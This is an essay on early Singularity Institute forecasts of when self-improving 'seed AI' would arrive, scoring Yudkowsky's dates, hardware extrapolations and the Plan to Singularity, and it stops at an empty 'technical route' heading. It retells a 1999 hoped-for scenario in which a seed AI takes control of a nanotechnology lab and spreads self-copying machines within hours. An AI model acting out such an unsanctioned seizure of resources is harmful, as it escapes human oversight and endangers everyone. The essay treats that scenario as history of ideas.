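# Early Singularity Institute forecasts of seed AI, 1996–2005, and how they fared

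## What was being predicted, by whom, and what counts as a prediction

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in July 2000 to build an artificial intelligence able to improve itself. Between about 1996 and 2005, Yudkowsky, his co-founders and others on the same internet mailing lists predicted when such a system would arrive, how many programmers it would take, how much computing power it would need and what sort of program it would be. Their best-known estimate put its arrival between 2005 and 2020. The Institute never built such a system. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now warns against building one.

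These forecasts are unusual because the forecasters meant to build seed AI themselves. Many of their dates therefore mix expectation with intention, and scoring them fairly depends on telling the two apart.

### The Singularity and seed AI

The founders took the word "Singularity" from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Yudkowsky kept the core of this idea in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), a strategy document that defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". This definition leaves out Moore's law and the general acceleration of technology, which many later writers included in the term.

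The Institute did not tie the Singularity to any one technology. Its introduction, which survives in a blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), lists human brain enhancement and direct links between brains and computers alongside AI. The Institute also explains there that it uses the name because models of the future break down once the future contains minds smarter than the modellers, just as models of physics break down at the centre of a black hole.

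Yudkowsky also used "Singularity" in a more demanding sense. As a goal, he wrote, it meant the existence of at least one "transhuman", a mind above the human level, with enough power to prevent catastrophe. A machine could be smarter than people without having that power. The plain definition is easier to meet, and the forecasts should be judged by it because the forecasters mostly defined the word that way.

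Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". In *Re: AI*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create nanotechnology. (The founders used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build objects atom by atom, and they feared that it would arrive before AI.) The *Plan* adds that a seed AI starts out below human ability, then grows into a human-level AI and eventually into something more.

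The meaning of "seed AI" was unsettled from the start. One correspondent replied that a philosophy list had been discussing "seed AI" eight months earlier, apparently as a name for artificial life. Yudkowsky answered that he had published the term before then and that the artificial-life people might have reinvented it with another meaning. Much later, the entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, added the words "without human intervention", which the 1999 definition lacks. A system that rewrites itself with engineers' help might meet the earlier definition but does not meet the later one.

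Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which each improvement to an AI makes it better at producing the next. Compilers show how this differs from ordinary improvement. They translate human-written code into machine instructions, and many also rearrange the code so that it runs faster. When such a compiler compiles its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. Repeating the process changes little, because the faster compiler uses the same methods as the old one. If the first pass had also made the compiler better at finding ways to speed up code, the second pass would find changes that the first had missed, and the third might find more.

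Writing to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) called this "strong" self-improvement and contrasted it with the "weak" kind found in human culture, where people accumulate knowledge that makes further knowledge easier to get, but their brains don't change. He concluded that although culture and the evolution of the human line both grew roughly exponentially, neither supplies a minimum speed for the early stages of a self-improving mind or a maximum speed for the later ones. Anyone who wanted to predict a date therefore needed more than the self-improvement loop, such as a trend in hardware or a schedule of work.

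Yudkowsky was less guarded about the speed of the final stretch. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length treatment of how to give an AI benevolent goals, he contrasted a slow takeoff of months or years with a hard takeoff of weeks or hours, and wrote that he thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely. This explains why he used one date for several events. Whether a forecast for 2010 refers to the seed AI, to human-level ability or to superintelligence hardly matters if a finished seed AI becomes superintelligent within weeks, but the forecast is ambiguous if that takes years.

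### The forecasters and their audience

Most of the surviving predictions are Yudkowsky's. He was born in September 1979, wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen, in November 1996, and was twenty when the Institute was founded on 27 July 2000. These dates come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would remove the biological limits on human life. The new Institute declared on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having benevolent goals.

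Two smaller mailing lists formed alongside the Extropians list. Yudkowsky launched the Singularitarian list in 1999 for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible" (*LIST: Singularitarians*, the list's charter). Membership was restricted, and the charter ruled out futuristic debate in favour of specific efforts and immediate choices. SL4 followed in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate comfortably.

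Much of the audience, then, wanted the predicted event to happen soon. Opinion on the Extropians list was more mixed. Yudkowsky wrote his 1999 definition of seed AI in reply to Rob Harris, a subscriber who had dismissed the idea of a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis as "crap."

### Forecasts, targets, conditionals and plans

A forecast is a statement of when the speaker expects something. In January 2002, a reader of the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky for his current view, because the reader remembered him naming 2006 but had found 2008 to 2025 in the archives. In *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that he did not recall the 2006 prediction and that his range was now 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He did not make this forecast conditional on funding or anything else, so it can be scored as given.

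A target date is a date by which a project aims to finish. Its author need not think it the most likely date, or even a likely one. The *Plan* set a target of 2010, with 2005 preferable, and Yudkowsky immediately added that this was "not the most likely date". He called the document an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than predicting it. His announcement of the document, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), omitted this disclaimer. Its only line on timing gave the target as 2010, assuming that work began soon.

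Yudkowsky's own term, a "CRNS" ("Current Rate No Singularity") date, falls between the two. It is the date at which a technology would arrive at the present pace, with no extra effort and no help from other new technologies. For AI he put it at 2020. Asked in September 1999 where that figure came from, Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *Re: Singularity?* that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have the job done by 2005. He hoped, then, that his involvement would save roughly fifteen years. Neither figure is the date he expected AI to arrive, since 2020 is a forecast about a world without his project and 2005 is a wish.

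A statement's precision does not show whether it was meant as a serious forecast. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, asking on 5 July 2007 for a day's use of the planet's spare computing power and announcing the next day that it was testing an AI. He gave these dates under the heading "hoped-for timeline", and no serious forecast in the record is nearly as exact.

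Conditional forecasts tie the outcome to some resource. The *Plan* projected that the Institute would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once a major sponsor or grants came in. Yudkowsky wrote that this might not be enough to reach the goal by 2005 or 2010, but that "given unlimited time" it would probably suffice. This forecast specifies a staffing level but no date, and quoting it without the clause about time makes it sound much bolder than it was.

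In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a 2014 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. They sort these into four types: timelines and outcomes; scenarios, which describe what follows if certain conditions hold; plans; and a mixed class of problems and general claims about the field. Although a plan sets out what to do rather than what will happen, they treat it as a special case of conditional prediction, because its author claims that carrying out the steps will achieve the goal.

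Forecasts and conditionals fit the scheme easily. Target dates have no place in it, which seems right, because an aim is neither true nor false. But an aim usually rests on a testable claim. Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, even where its author might object, and they warn against using the exercise to exaggerate an opponent's position or understate one's own. Applied to the target of 2010, their method gives roughly the claim that a determined effort, begun in 2000, had a real chance of producing a seed AI within ten years. That is weaker than a forecast for 2010, though it could still be wrong.

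A plan read as a conditional prediction cannot fail if nobody carries it out. *The Plan to Singularity* called for an open-source AI project that would grow into an industry. By September 2000, according to the Timelines wiki, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of it obsolete. The industry never came into being, so strictly the conditional remains untested. But Yudkowsky dropped the plan because he had become more optimistic, and his new belief was itself a prediction. He explained in a note at the head of the document that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private team to build one with fewer resources than he had thought, and that the old strategy would serve as a fallback if the problem proved harder.

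Researchers who compile statistics on AI forecasts have to leave out some detail. In an earlier paper, Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of 95 timeline predictions to a single date, which made the predictions comparable but dropped every range and proviso. A report on one small group's forecasts can keep these details.

### Inside and outside views

A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case at hand. Someone planning a new kitchen, for example, can list the jobs, allow some days for each and add them up to six weeks. A forecaster taking the outside view looks at how long similar projects took. If most of the neighbours' kitchens took three months, this one probably will too. The past cases that the forecaster treats as similar, here the neighbours' kitchens, are called the reference class.

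Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some domains. Psychologists who study the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, recommend it for much the same reason. But choosing the reference class is difficult, and Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters rarely justify their choice. Yudkowsky did consider the record of earlier attempts, but his reference class had only one member. He argued in the *Plan* that the only real attempt at a whole mind had been Eurisko, a program by the researcher Douglas Lenat that devised and revised its own rules of thumb. Since Eurisko "did pretty well", he saw no long history of failure to contend with. A critic who counted every AI programme since the 1950s that had promised general intelligence would have reached a much more pessimistic estimate.

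### What to score

A prediction can be wrong about the year and right about the kind of machine, so this report scores its parts separately. The date is correct if a smarter-than-human AI, or a seed AI on its way to becoming one, existed by the time stated. Team size is the number of people needed to do the work, with the group that writes the core program counted separately from the industry that supplies its tools and computers. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run the system, measured in operations or in operations per second.

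The last score is for technical route, meaning the kind of program and how it would be made. Yudkowsky was firmer about this than about any date. He wrote that a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of original coding and architectural design, and that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would not produce one. This is one of the easiest statements from the period to check against later events.

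### The state of the sources

Few of these documents survive in their original form. Yudkowsky revised his essays in place and numbered the versions, the original sites are gone, and only scattered archives and mirrors remain. The available copy of *The Plan to Singularity* is version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001, sixteen months after the first release. It mixes text written before and after the Institute was founded. For example, a section on how to set up an institute opens with a note that this has already happened. The January 2000 announcement still has the original table of contents, which helps show what the first version covered, but not the text.

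"Staring into the Singularity" is harder to date. AI Impacts, in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, lists version 1.2.5 under 1996, with a Singularity date of 2021. An online catalogue entry dates the same version to May 2001. The 2021 figure may not have appeared in the 1996 text, since the forecaster, who was seventeen that year, could have changed the estimate by 2001.

Even mailing list messages, which people don't normally revise, can contain small, harmless changes. Yudkowsky's February 2002 message to Goertzel now ends with a link to intelligence.org, an address the organisation began using in 2013. The archive page dates from July 2013, so someone evidently replaced the old address throughout. His January 2002 message to the Extropians list, in an archive generated that November, still has the original address, singinst.org. Original dates can also be wrong. The charter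 of the Singularitarian list gives the list's starting date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", but that day was a Thursday.

Quotations change further outside the archives. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as guessing that "our final stage of seed AI, going critical" would come between 2005 and 2020. In the original sentence, the Institute described its final-stage AI as reaching "transhumanity". The site then enters the predicted arrival as 2010, the later of the two years the Institute thought most probable, so its score does not reflect the range.

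## The first dates, 1996–1999: 2035 and 2025, from the growth of computing speed

Yudkowsky based his earliest dates on the growth of computing speed. Unlike the Institute's later forecasts, they did not depend on any particular team or design. He explained the reasoning in "Staring into the Singularity", although forecasting was not the essay's main purpose. In *Sites*, a message announcing the essay to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1996) described it as an attempt to impress on readers how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and he mentioned no date.

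A commenter on the LessWrong post *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* found no version of the essay older than 2000, and by then Yudkowsky had added links to the Institute's website. In 2005 Laurel Papworth, an Australian writer on online communities, copied the opening into a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, so the argument survives at least as it stood nine years after he first published it.

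### The doubling series

The argument starts from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky restated this as every two years *of work*, because people have to design the faster chips. Once AIs do that work, he argued, speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the AIs experience them. An AI on a computer twice as fast gets through a subjective year in six calendar months.

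Suppose AIs reach human equivalence and take over chip research. They need two years for the first doubling of computing speed, as people did. They move to the new chips, think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The doublings after that take six months, three months and six weeks.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since human equivalence | Speed afterwards (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
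| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 3.875 years | 32 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 1,024 |

The doubling times, in years, add up to S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … Halving every term gives the same series without its opening 2, so S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4. In this model, the AIs go through infinitely many doublings, and infinitely many subjective years, within four calendar years. (If they moved to faster hardware continuously, without waiting for each new generation of chips, the limit would fall after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9.) Real computers would reach physical limits long before that, but even five doublings would leave the AIs thinking 32 times as fast as people. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.

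The series converges only if nothing but thinking takes time. Suppose half of each two-year cycle is spent building factories and running physical tests, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years, and never less than one. Progress ends up about twice as fast as before, but never becomes infinite. The argument also depends on every doubling needing the same amount of research. If each needed twice as much as the one before, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and computers would keep doubling in speed every two years.

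Yudkowsky later had similar doubts. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he guessed that much faster computers would barely help Intel's engineers, perhaps cutting the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen, because computing power was not what limited their work. But that guess is about engineers with faster tools, while the engineers in the essay think faster themselves. *New report* (2013), his announcement of a long study of self-improvement, is more relevant. It lists as an open problem whether, and by how much, the technologies for sensing and manipulating the world would slow down faster thinkers.

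Computer chess offers some evidence on whether output keeps pace with computing power. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the playing strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Strength rose linearly for more than thirty years, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If research behaves like chess, each doubling of speed adds a fixed gain and no runaway follows. However, a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Research output has no agreed unit, and whether its growth looks linear or exponential depends on the unit chosen.

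Yudkowsky did not intend the series as a forecast. In August 2001 Charles Hixson, a subscriber to the list, took a doubling time of eighteen months, halved it repeatedly starting from that March, and found that the curve went vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it would begin only once human-equivalent AI researchers existed. He expected the real event to take only weeks, since such an AI could improve its own software and take over more hardware without waiting for new chips.

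### From a hardware trend to a year

The doubling series therefore adds at most four years to a forecast. The rest depends almost entirely on when AI reaches human equivalence, which the essay calculates separately. The calculation uses the speed of current computers (C), the time that speed takes to double (D) and the raw processing power of the human brain (B). The number of doublings still to come is log₂(B/C), and multiplying it by D gives the wait in years. In the text that Papworth copied, Yudkowsky wrote that the numbers match in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner. Vinge had relied largely on the same hardware trend for his thirty-year forecast of 1993.

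Yudkowsky later put the brain's computing power at 10^17 operations per second, which he expected machines to reach in 2025. He mentioned this figure in January 2001, when Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, asked for evidence and peer review behind his newer, lower estimate. He answered that he had never made a career out of the old figure either, and that he saw his responsibility as picking the best available argument and making his best guess from it.

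He did not say how he had reached 2025, but a simple extrapolation gives similar dates. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^17 would require a 100,000-fold increase, or 16.6 doublings, which would take until 2022 at eighteen months per doubling or until 2030 at two years per doubling.

In this example, a small disagreement about the doubling time moved the date by eight years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's processing power would move it by only five to seven, because computing speed grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings. This tolerance is the method's main attraction, since nobody knew the brain's processing power to within a factor of ten. But by 2001 Yudkowsky had cut his estimate by three or four orders of magnitude, enough to make the date fifteen to twenty years earlier at the faster doubling rate.

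### How good the evidence is for 2035 and 2025

The claim that Yudkowsky once predicted 2035 comes from a list member's memory. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger wrote that Yudkowsky's web articles had been the first to persuade him that the Singularity might come within his lifetime. Fehlinger said the date had been 2035, if he remembered correctly, when he would be 83, and had since moved to 2025 and then 2008. Yudkowsky did not correct him, but explained why the date had moved. He said he had earlier pictured a far-off day when the whole human race would network its computing power and use all its accumulated programming expertise to build a seed AI.

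The attribution of 2025 to Yudkowsky is secure, because he cited it as his own estimate the next day. The attribution of 2035 is much less secure. In October 1997 Yudkowsky had credited that date, also from memory, to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who he thought had made the first calculation, in about 1980 or 1984, of when human-equivalent AI would arrive. Fehlinger may have read about Moravec's date in one of Yudkowsky's articles and remembered it as Yudkowsky's, or Yudkowsky may equally have adopted it for a while. The surviving text of the essay gives 2021, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

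In the 1997 message he named 2008 as the most probable year, so his dates did not simply grow nearer as time passed. He reached 2008 by what he called his "oddest calculating method yet". Between 1980 and 1995, he reasoned, predictions of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier every year. If that continued, the predicted date and the current date would meet halfway through 2007, which he rounded up. He was at least half joking, and said that he found the argument compelling "perhaps because it sounds so meta". But he had 2008 in mind before there was an Institute or a plan to fit the date to.

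Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, objected that AI had been twenty to thirty years away since the 1950s. He suggested that people tend to predict wonders at that distance because it is far enough off for anything to seem possible. Yudkowsky replied that the old predictions had been "wild optimism", whereas he was extrapolating from past rates of progress. This distinction is fair for hardware, but no one had measured a past rate of progress towards human-level AI, whose arrival he wanted to date.

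Finney also expected computer technology to stop advancing within ten years, as the features on silicon chips became too small to shrink further. Papworth also questioned such extrapolation, following her quotation from the essay with an old joke in which Elvis impersonators, multiplying at their current rate, make up a third of the world's population by 2019. But the hardware half of Yudkowsky's method was sound. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers put more processors to work side by side, and the amount of calculation that a dollar could buy kept rising.

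### Whether brain-sized hardware gives a date

The weaker half was the assumption that a computer as powerful as the brain would soon be as intelligent as one. Yudkowsky (1998) questioned this in *Singularity Analysis*. He estimated that a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, because programmers would be awkwardly imitating something they did not understand. If programmers turned out to be more efficient than the processes that wire up the brain, a tenth of the brain's power might be enough. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, which is ten doublings of computing power, or fifteen to twenty years. He also thought that an AI with human-equivalent ability and no spare computing power could stall for years, though probably for no more than ten.

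By 2021 Yudkowsky had rejected this whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his long imaginary dialogue, argues that the arrival of AI depends on the available computing power, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power needed to build one with that knowledge (Yudkowsky, 2021). As knowledge accumulates, the power needed must fall from year to year, and AI arrives when the rising available power meets it. Forecasters can graph the available power, but they can't predict when AI will arrive because they have no graph of the knowledge and almost no information about how it changes the power needed.

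Yudkowsky's best argument compares computing power with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI should have arrived when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He held that they use calculation just as differently, so matching the brain's operations per second is no better a guide to when AI will arrive. He included his younger self, "a certain teenager", among those who had tried to predict AI's arrival this way and failed, but he objected to drawing conclusions about other people's competence from his own youthful mistake.

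Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, gave the strongest reply in the comments. He pointed out that over the field's history, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. More computing power improves AI directly. It also helps researchers find better software, because they can run more experiments and because some methods only become worthwhile on large machines. Shulman thought that forecasts based on inputs should include labour and time but give the most weight to computing power, because it changes most. If he is right, the hardware trend is informative even though nobody knows exactly how much computing power AI requires.

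Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, supported this with measurements from chess. With the algorithms of the late 2010s, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the computing power that the winner paid for. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, it would have spent less than a thousandth as much on computing as the winner did, so hardware looks far more important by that test. But Christiano added that the result reverses if the goal is to match the programs of 2015, because the old algorithms hardly improve on modern machines.

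Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pressed this weakness by asking whether any plausible amount of computing power would let classical chess-style search match AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, or let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more computing power helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. This seems the most reasonable way to combine the evidence, and it limits what forecasting from computing speed, as was done in the 1990s, could achieve. Growth in hardware makes progress likely over the long run, but in any given decade the field may lack an algorithm that can use the added computing power.

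Christiano and others also accused Yudkowsky of misreading Moravec. According to the dialogue, Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted that strong AI would arrive in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach the ten trillion operations per second that he estimated for the brain. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but strong AI had not arrived by 2010. The passage that Christiano quoted, however, is about hardware. It predicts that a humanlike computer would be affordable for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030, and Christiano read the book as expecting transformative AI somewhere between those dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", skimmed the book and found a forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by 2038. The essayist Gwern Branwen added that Moravec thought serious research could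 begin only once the hardware was cheap, and would then need time. Yudkowsky answered only that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and a later version of 1998. The critics' case is stronger. It doesn't affect the electricity argument, but it removes the dialogue's best example of the method failing.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried a more careful version of the method. She estimated from several biological comparisons how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Yudkowsky's figure of 10^17 operations per second was only the speed needed to run a mind and left out the computation needed to train it. (At that speed a computer would finish the 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3 in about twelve days.) Cotra's report was the main target of the 2021 dialogue, and *Reply to Eliezer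 on Biological Anchors* objected that most of Yudkowsky's criticism attacked assumptions the report explicitly did not make.

The blogger Scott Alexander checked Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She had been close on the price of computing and companies' willingness to pay for it, but she had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. She also made some smaller errors in the same direction. Overall, she had expected AI's effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold, a gap that compounds to a factor of more than 200 in five years. Putting the observed rates into an updated version of her model brings its date forward from 2043 to 2030.

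Alexander concluded that the approach was basically right and had failed because of one bad number. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that Yudkowsky was right about the method as well as the date. Developers had learned to improve AI by letting it calculate for longer before answering, which a model based on the growth of training runs could not have predicted. A commenter there thought that the new technique had yielded roughly two years of nearly free progress without changing the longer trend. Either way, the largest error was in the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. Cotra had estimated this growth, but the calculation in "Staring into the Singularity" did not include it.

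## The Plan to Singularity, 1999–2000: a target of 2005 to 2010, set by a race with nanotechnology

The most exact date in the record is January 8, 2008, from the "hoped-for timeline" that Yudkowsky posted in October 1999, ten weeks before he released *The Plan to Singularity*. In the timeline, the Singularity Institute has founded Planetary Computing Day, when people donate the world's spare processor time to a charity on the eighth of each month. The Institute receives the January 2008 donation and starts running its seed AI that day. At 9 a.m. Eastern time the AI breaks through a bottleneck and begins rewriting itself. By 10 it controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement. By 11 a self-copying machine is spreading through the atmosphere, and at 2 p.m. the Singularity occurs across the planet.

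Yudkowsky presented this story as the way "we ought to run things", so its failure to come true on 8 January 2008 doesn't count against him. But it contains assumptions he held in earnest. His entry for 1999 to 2007, when somebody would have to write the AI, is "Nothing much happens". The last stretch takes hours, and nobody outside one room knows about it until it is over.

Yudkowsky soon gave up the idea of running the final program on computers across the internet. In the *Plan*, he explained that this would attract protest and regulation, and that he had thrown out long sections of a draft that relied on it. If the Institute's own machines were too weak, it would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If no computer was powerful enough, it would carry on with its research and try again later.

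### How far away each technology looked

The *Plan* sets its target by comparing CRNS dates, which assume that work on each technology continues at its present pace without help from the others.

| Technology | CRNS date in the *Plan* |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2012 at even odds, later revised to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices linking brains to computers | 2020 |
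| People modified in childhood, now old enough to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (moving a mind from a brain to a computer) | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

Yudkowsky gave a range of dates only for nanotechnology. For everything else he gave a single year, which he called a best guess, and didn't say where it came from. His nanotechnology estimate started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, as predicting it for 2015. After allowing for other experts' guesses and later news, Yudkowsky gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the midpoint earlier. He had been using 2015 as recently as July 1999.

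One of these guesses, 2040 for uploading, stayed in the *Plan* even though Yudkowsky couldn't identify its source. He had attributed it to an article by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, but a subscriber to the Extropians list who signed himself den Otter looked the article up and couldn't find the date. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, conceded the point and added that Merkle had proposed only a wiring diagram of the brain, which would not be enough for uploading. He said he still seemed to recall an estimate of 2040 from somewhere.

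Den Otter also doubted that the dates were consistent, and asked why uploading would take another 25 years if nanotechnology arrived in 2015 and was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky replied that CRNS dates exclude such help by definition, and offered a second timeline that starts when nanotechnology arrives. He expected military nanomachines after three months, spaceships after six, shields against runaway replicators after a year, a lunar colony after two years and uploading after four. Den Otter's complaint was fair, because these figures put uploading in 2019, a year before Yudkowsky's date for AI. But military nanomachines came first, and Yudkowsky thought that no shield would ever stop them, so he did not expect civilisation to reach the later stages.

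### Why he expected a war

At the start of 1999, *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) named two likely ends for humanity. One was "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the planet after careless researchers publish their methods. The other was a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought humanity's main hope was a "quick kill via AI", preferably through an open-source project on the scale of Linux, the free operating system built by volunteers. He expected the matter to be settled by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

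Yudkowsky thought that nanoweapons would weaken deterrence. Nuclear powers avoid fighting partly because each can see what the other is building and could retaliate after an attack. He thought nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unseen, better suited to a first strike and more rewarding to use, so a nuclear power that feared falling behind might attack before its rival was ready. By November, after reading about the First World War, he had stopped worrying about grey goo, which he thought any competent designer could prevent, and feared only deliberate war.

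The deterrence argument is reasonable, but it concerns weapons that nobody had built and governments whose reactions nobody knew. Yudkowsky admitted in the *Plan* that he found it difficult to visualise how the descent into chaos would go, but he still treated that descent as the default. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. His realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, and his best case was 2006. He expected nanotechnological war before 2015, possibly as early as 2003.

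Another subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, told him that such talk looked as detached from reality as Scientology. Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1% chance of Earth being destroyed, and asked why it couldn't be 10%, 70% or 95%. That is a good answer to someone who rules out high numbers in advance, but it is not a reason to choose 70%.

This danger was Yudkowsky's whole reason for hurrying. A fuller quotation of the March message survives in a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*. In the message, he wrote that, from an altruistic perspective, he didn't care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years, except that every year of waiting gave humanity another chance to destroy itself. The post mocks this reasoning by extending it until even a minuscule chance of preventing extinction justifies unlimited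 spending. This misrepresents his argument, which did not rely on a minuscule chance. He thought catastrophe was the most likely outcome, and his hurry was justified only if that estimate was right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom shared the broader view. The post quotes him arguing in 2002 that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, because it would help against other dangers while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

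Den Otter raised a more serious objection, that Yudkowsky was racing towards the greater danger. People could hide from mindless machines or fight them, but could do neither against a superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that either could destroy the world, so the difference in power hardly mattered, and that only an AI could have a conscience. He also wondered whether any technology that could save the world could blow it up two years earlier. The case for the race depends more on whether AI is the safer technology than on any date, because reaching AI first doesn't help if the AI is as deadly as the war. MIRI now warns against building such a system, a position much closer to den Otter's.

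### From the deadline to the target

If nanotechnology arrived around 2010 and led to war, an AI due in 2020 would come too late. Either nanotechnology had to come about ten years later or AI about ten years sooner, and Yudkowsky did not think anyone could hold nanotechnology back. Uploading would have had to arrive thirty years early, and its technologies were hard to speed up. But AI looked easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate, and he hoped for growth like that of the World Wide Web in the years just before. He therefore set the target at 2005 to 2010.

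His own probabilities for nanotechnology left little time to build AI first, which explains why he preferred 2005. If the chance outside each of his ranges is split evenly between early and late arrival, nanotechnology has a 2.5% chance of arriving before 2002, 17.5% before 2007 and 50% before 2012. Interpolating between those points gives an AI finished in 2005 roughly a 12% chance of coming too late, and one finished in 2010 about a 37% chance. Once he moved the midpoint to 2010, an AI finished that year would have had only even odds of coming first.

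Elsewhere in the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that the deadline was starting to look more like 2005, which he called "damned tenuous". A long section on what to do if nanotechnology arrived first proposes survival stations in space and a "brute-force" seed AI, designed in advance, that would make up for its stupidity by using the enormous computers that nanotechnology would allow. It also suggests making people more intelligent by attaching tiny devices to their brain cells, and storing AI research where it would survive a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia.

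This reasoning set a deadline for the work without estimating how long it would take. Yudkowsky understood the distinction. When he began drafting the document in June 1999, he remarked that a futurist sees possibilities where a Singularitarian sees goals, and he called 2010 the "probable deadline" for beating more destructive technologies.

Yudkowsky estimated times for the early stages but warned that all the times were "wild guesses" and more likely to stretch than to shrink. He hoped to open the project's new programming language to volunteers within six to twelve months and to have it stable enough for AI work in one to two years. He expected the first AI framework to do something impressive after two to three years and to be ready for businesses about a year later. He didn't expect many users for at least four years, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch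 unrealistic".

He allowed six years for everything after that, provided that the first four had set off a commercial rush into AI. The six years were simply the remainder of a ten-year schedule. Almost all the unprecedented work fell within them, including the creation of a mind, which he described as the hardest solvable intellectual task in existence. He thought it pointless to schedule this period in detail because the plans would change. That was sensible, but it left most of the decade without an estimate. Because his schedule put the first large group of users in 2004, the preferred date of 2005 was already close to impossible.

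### The technical route

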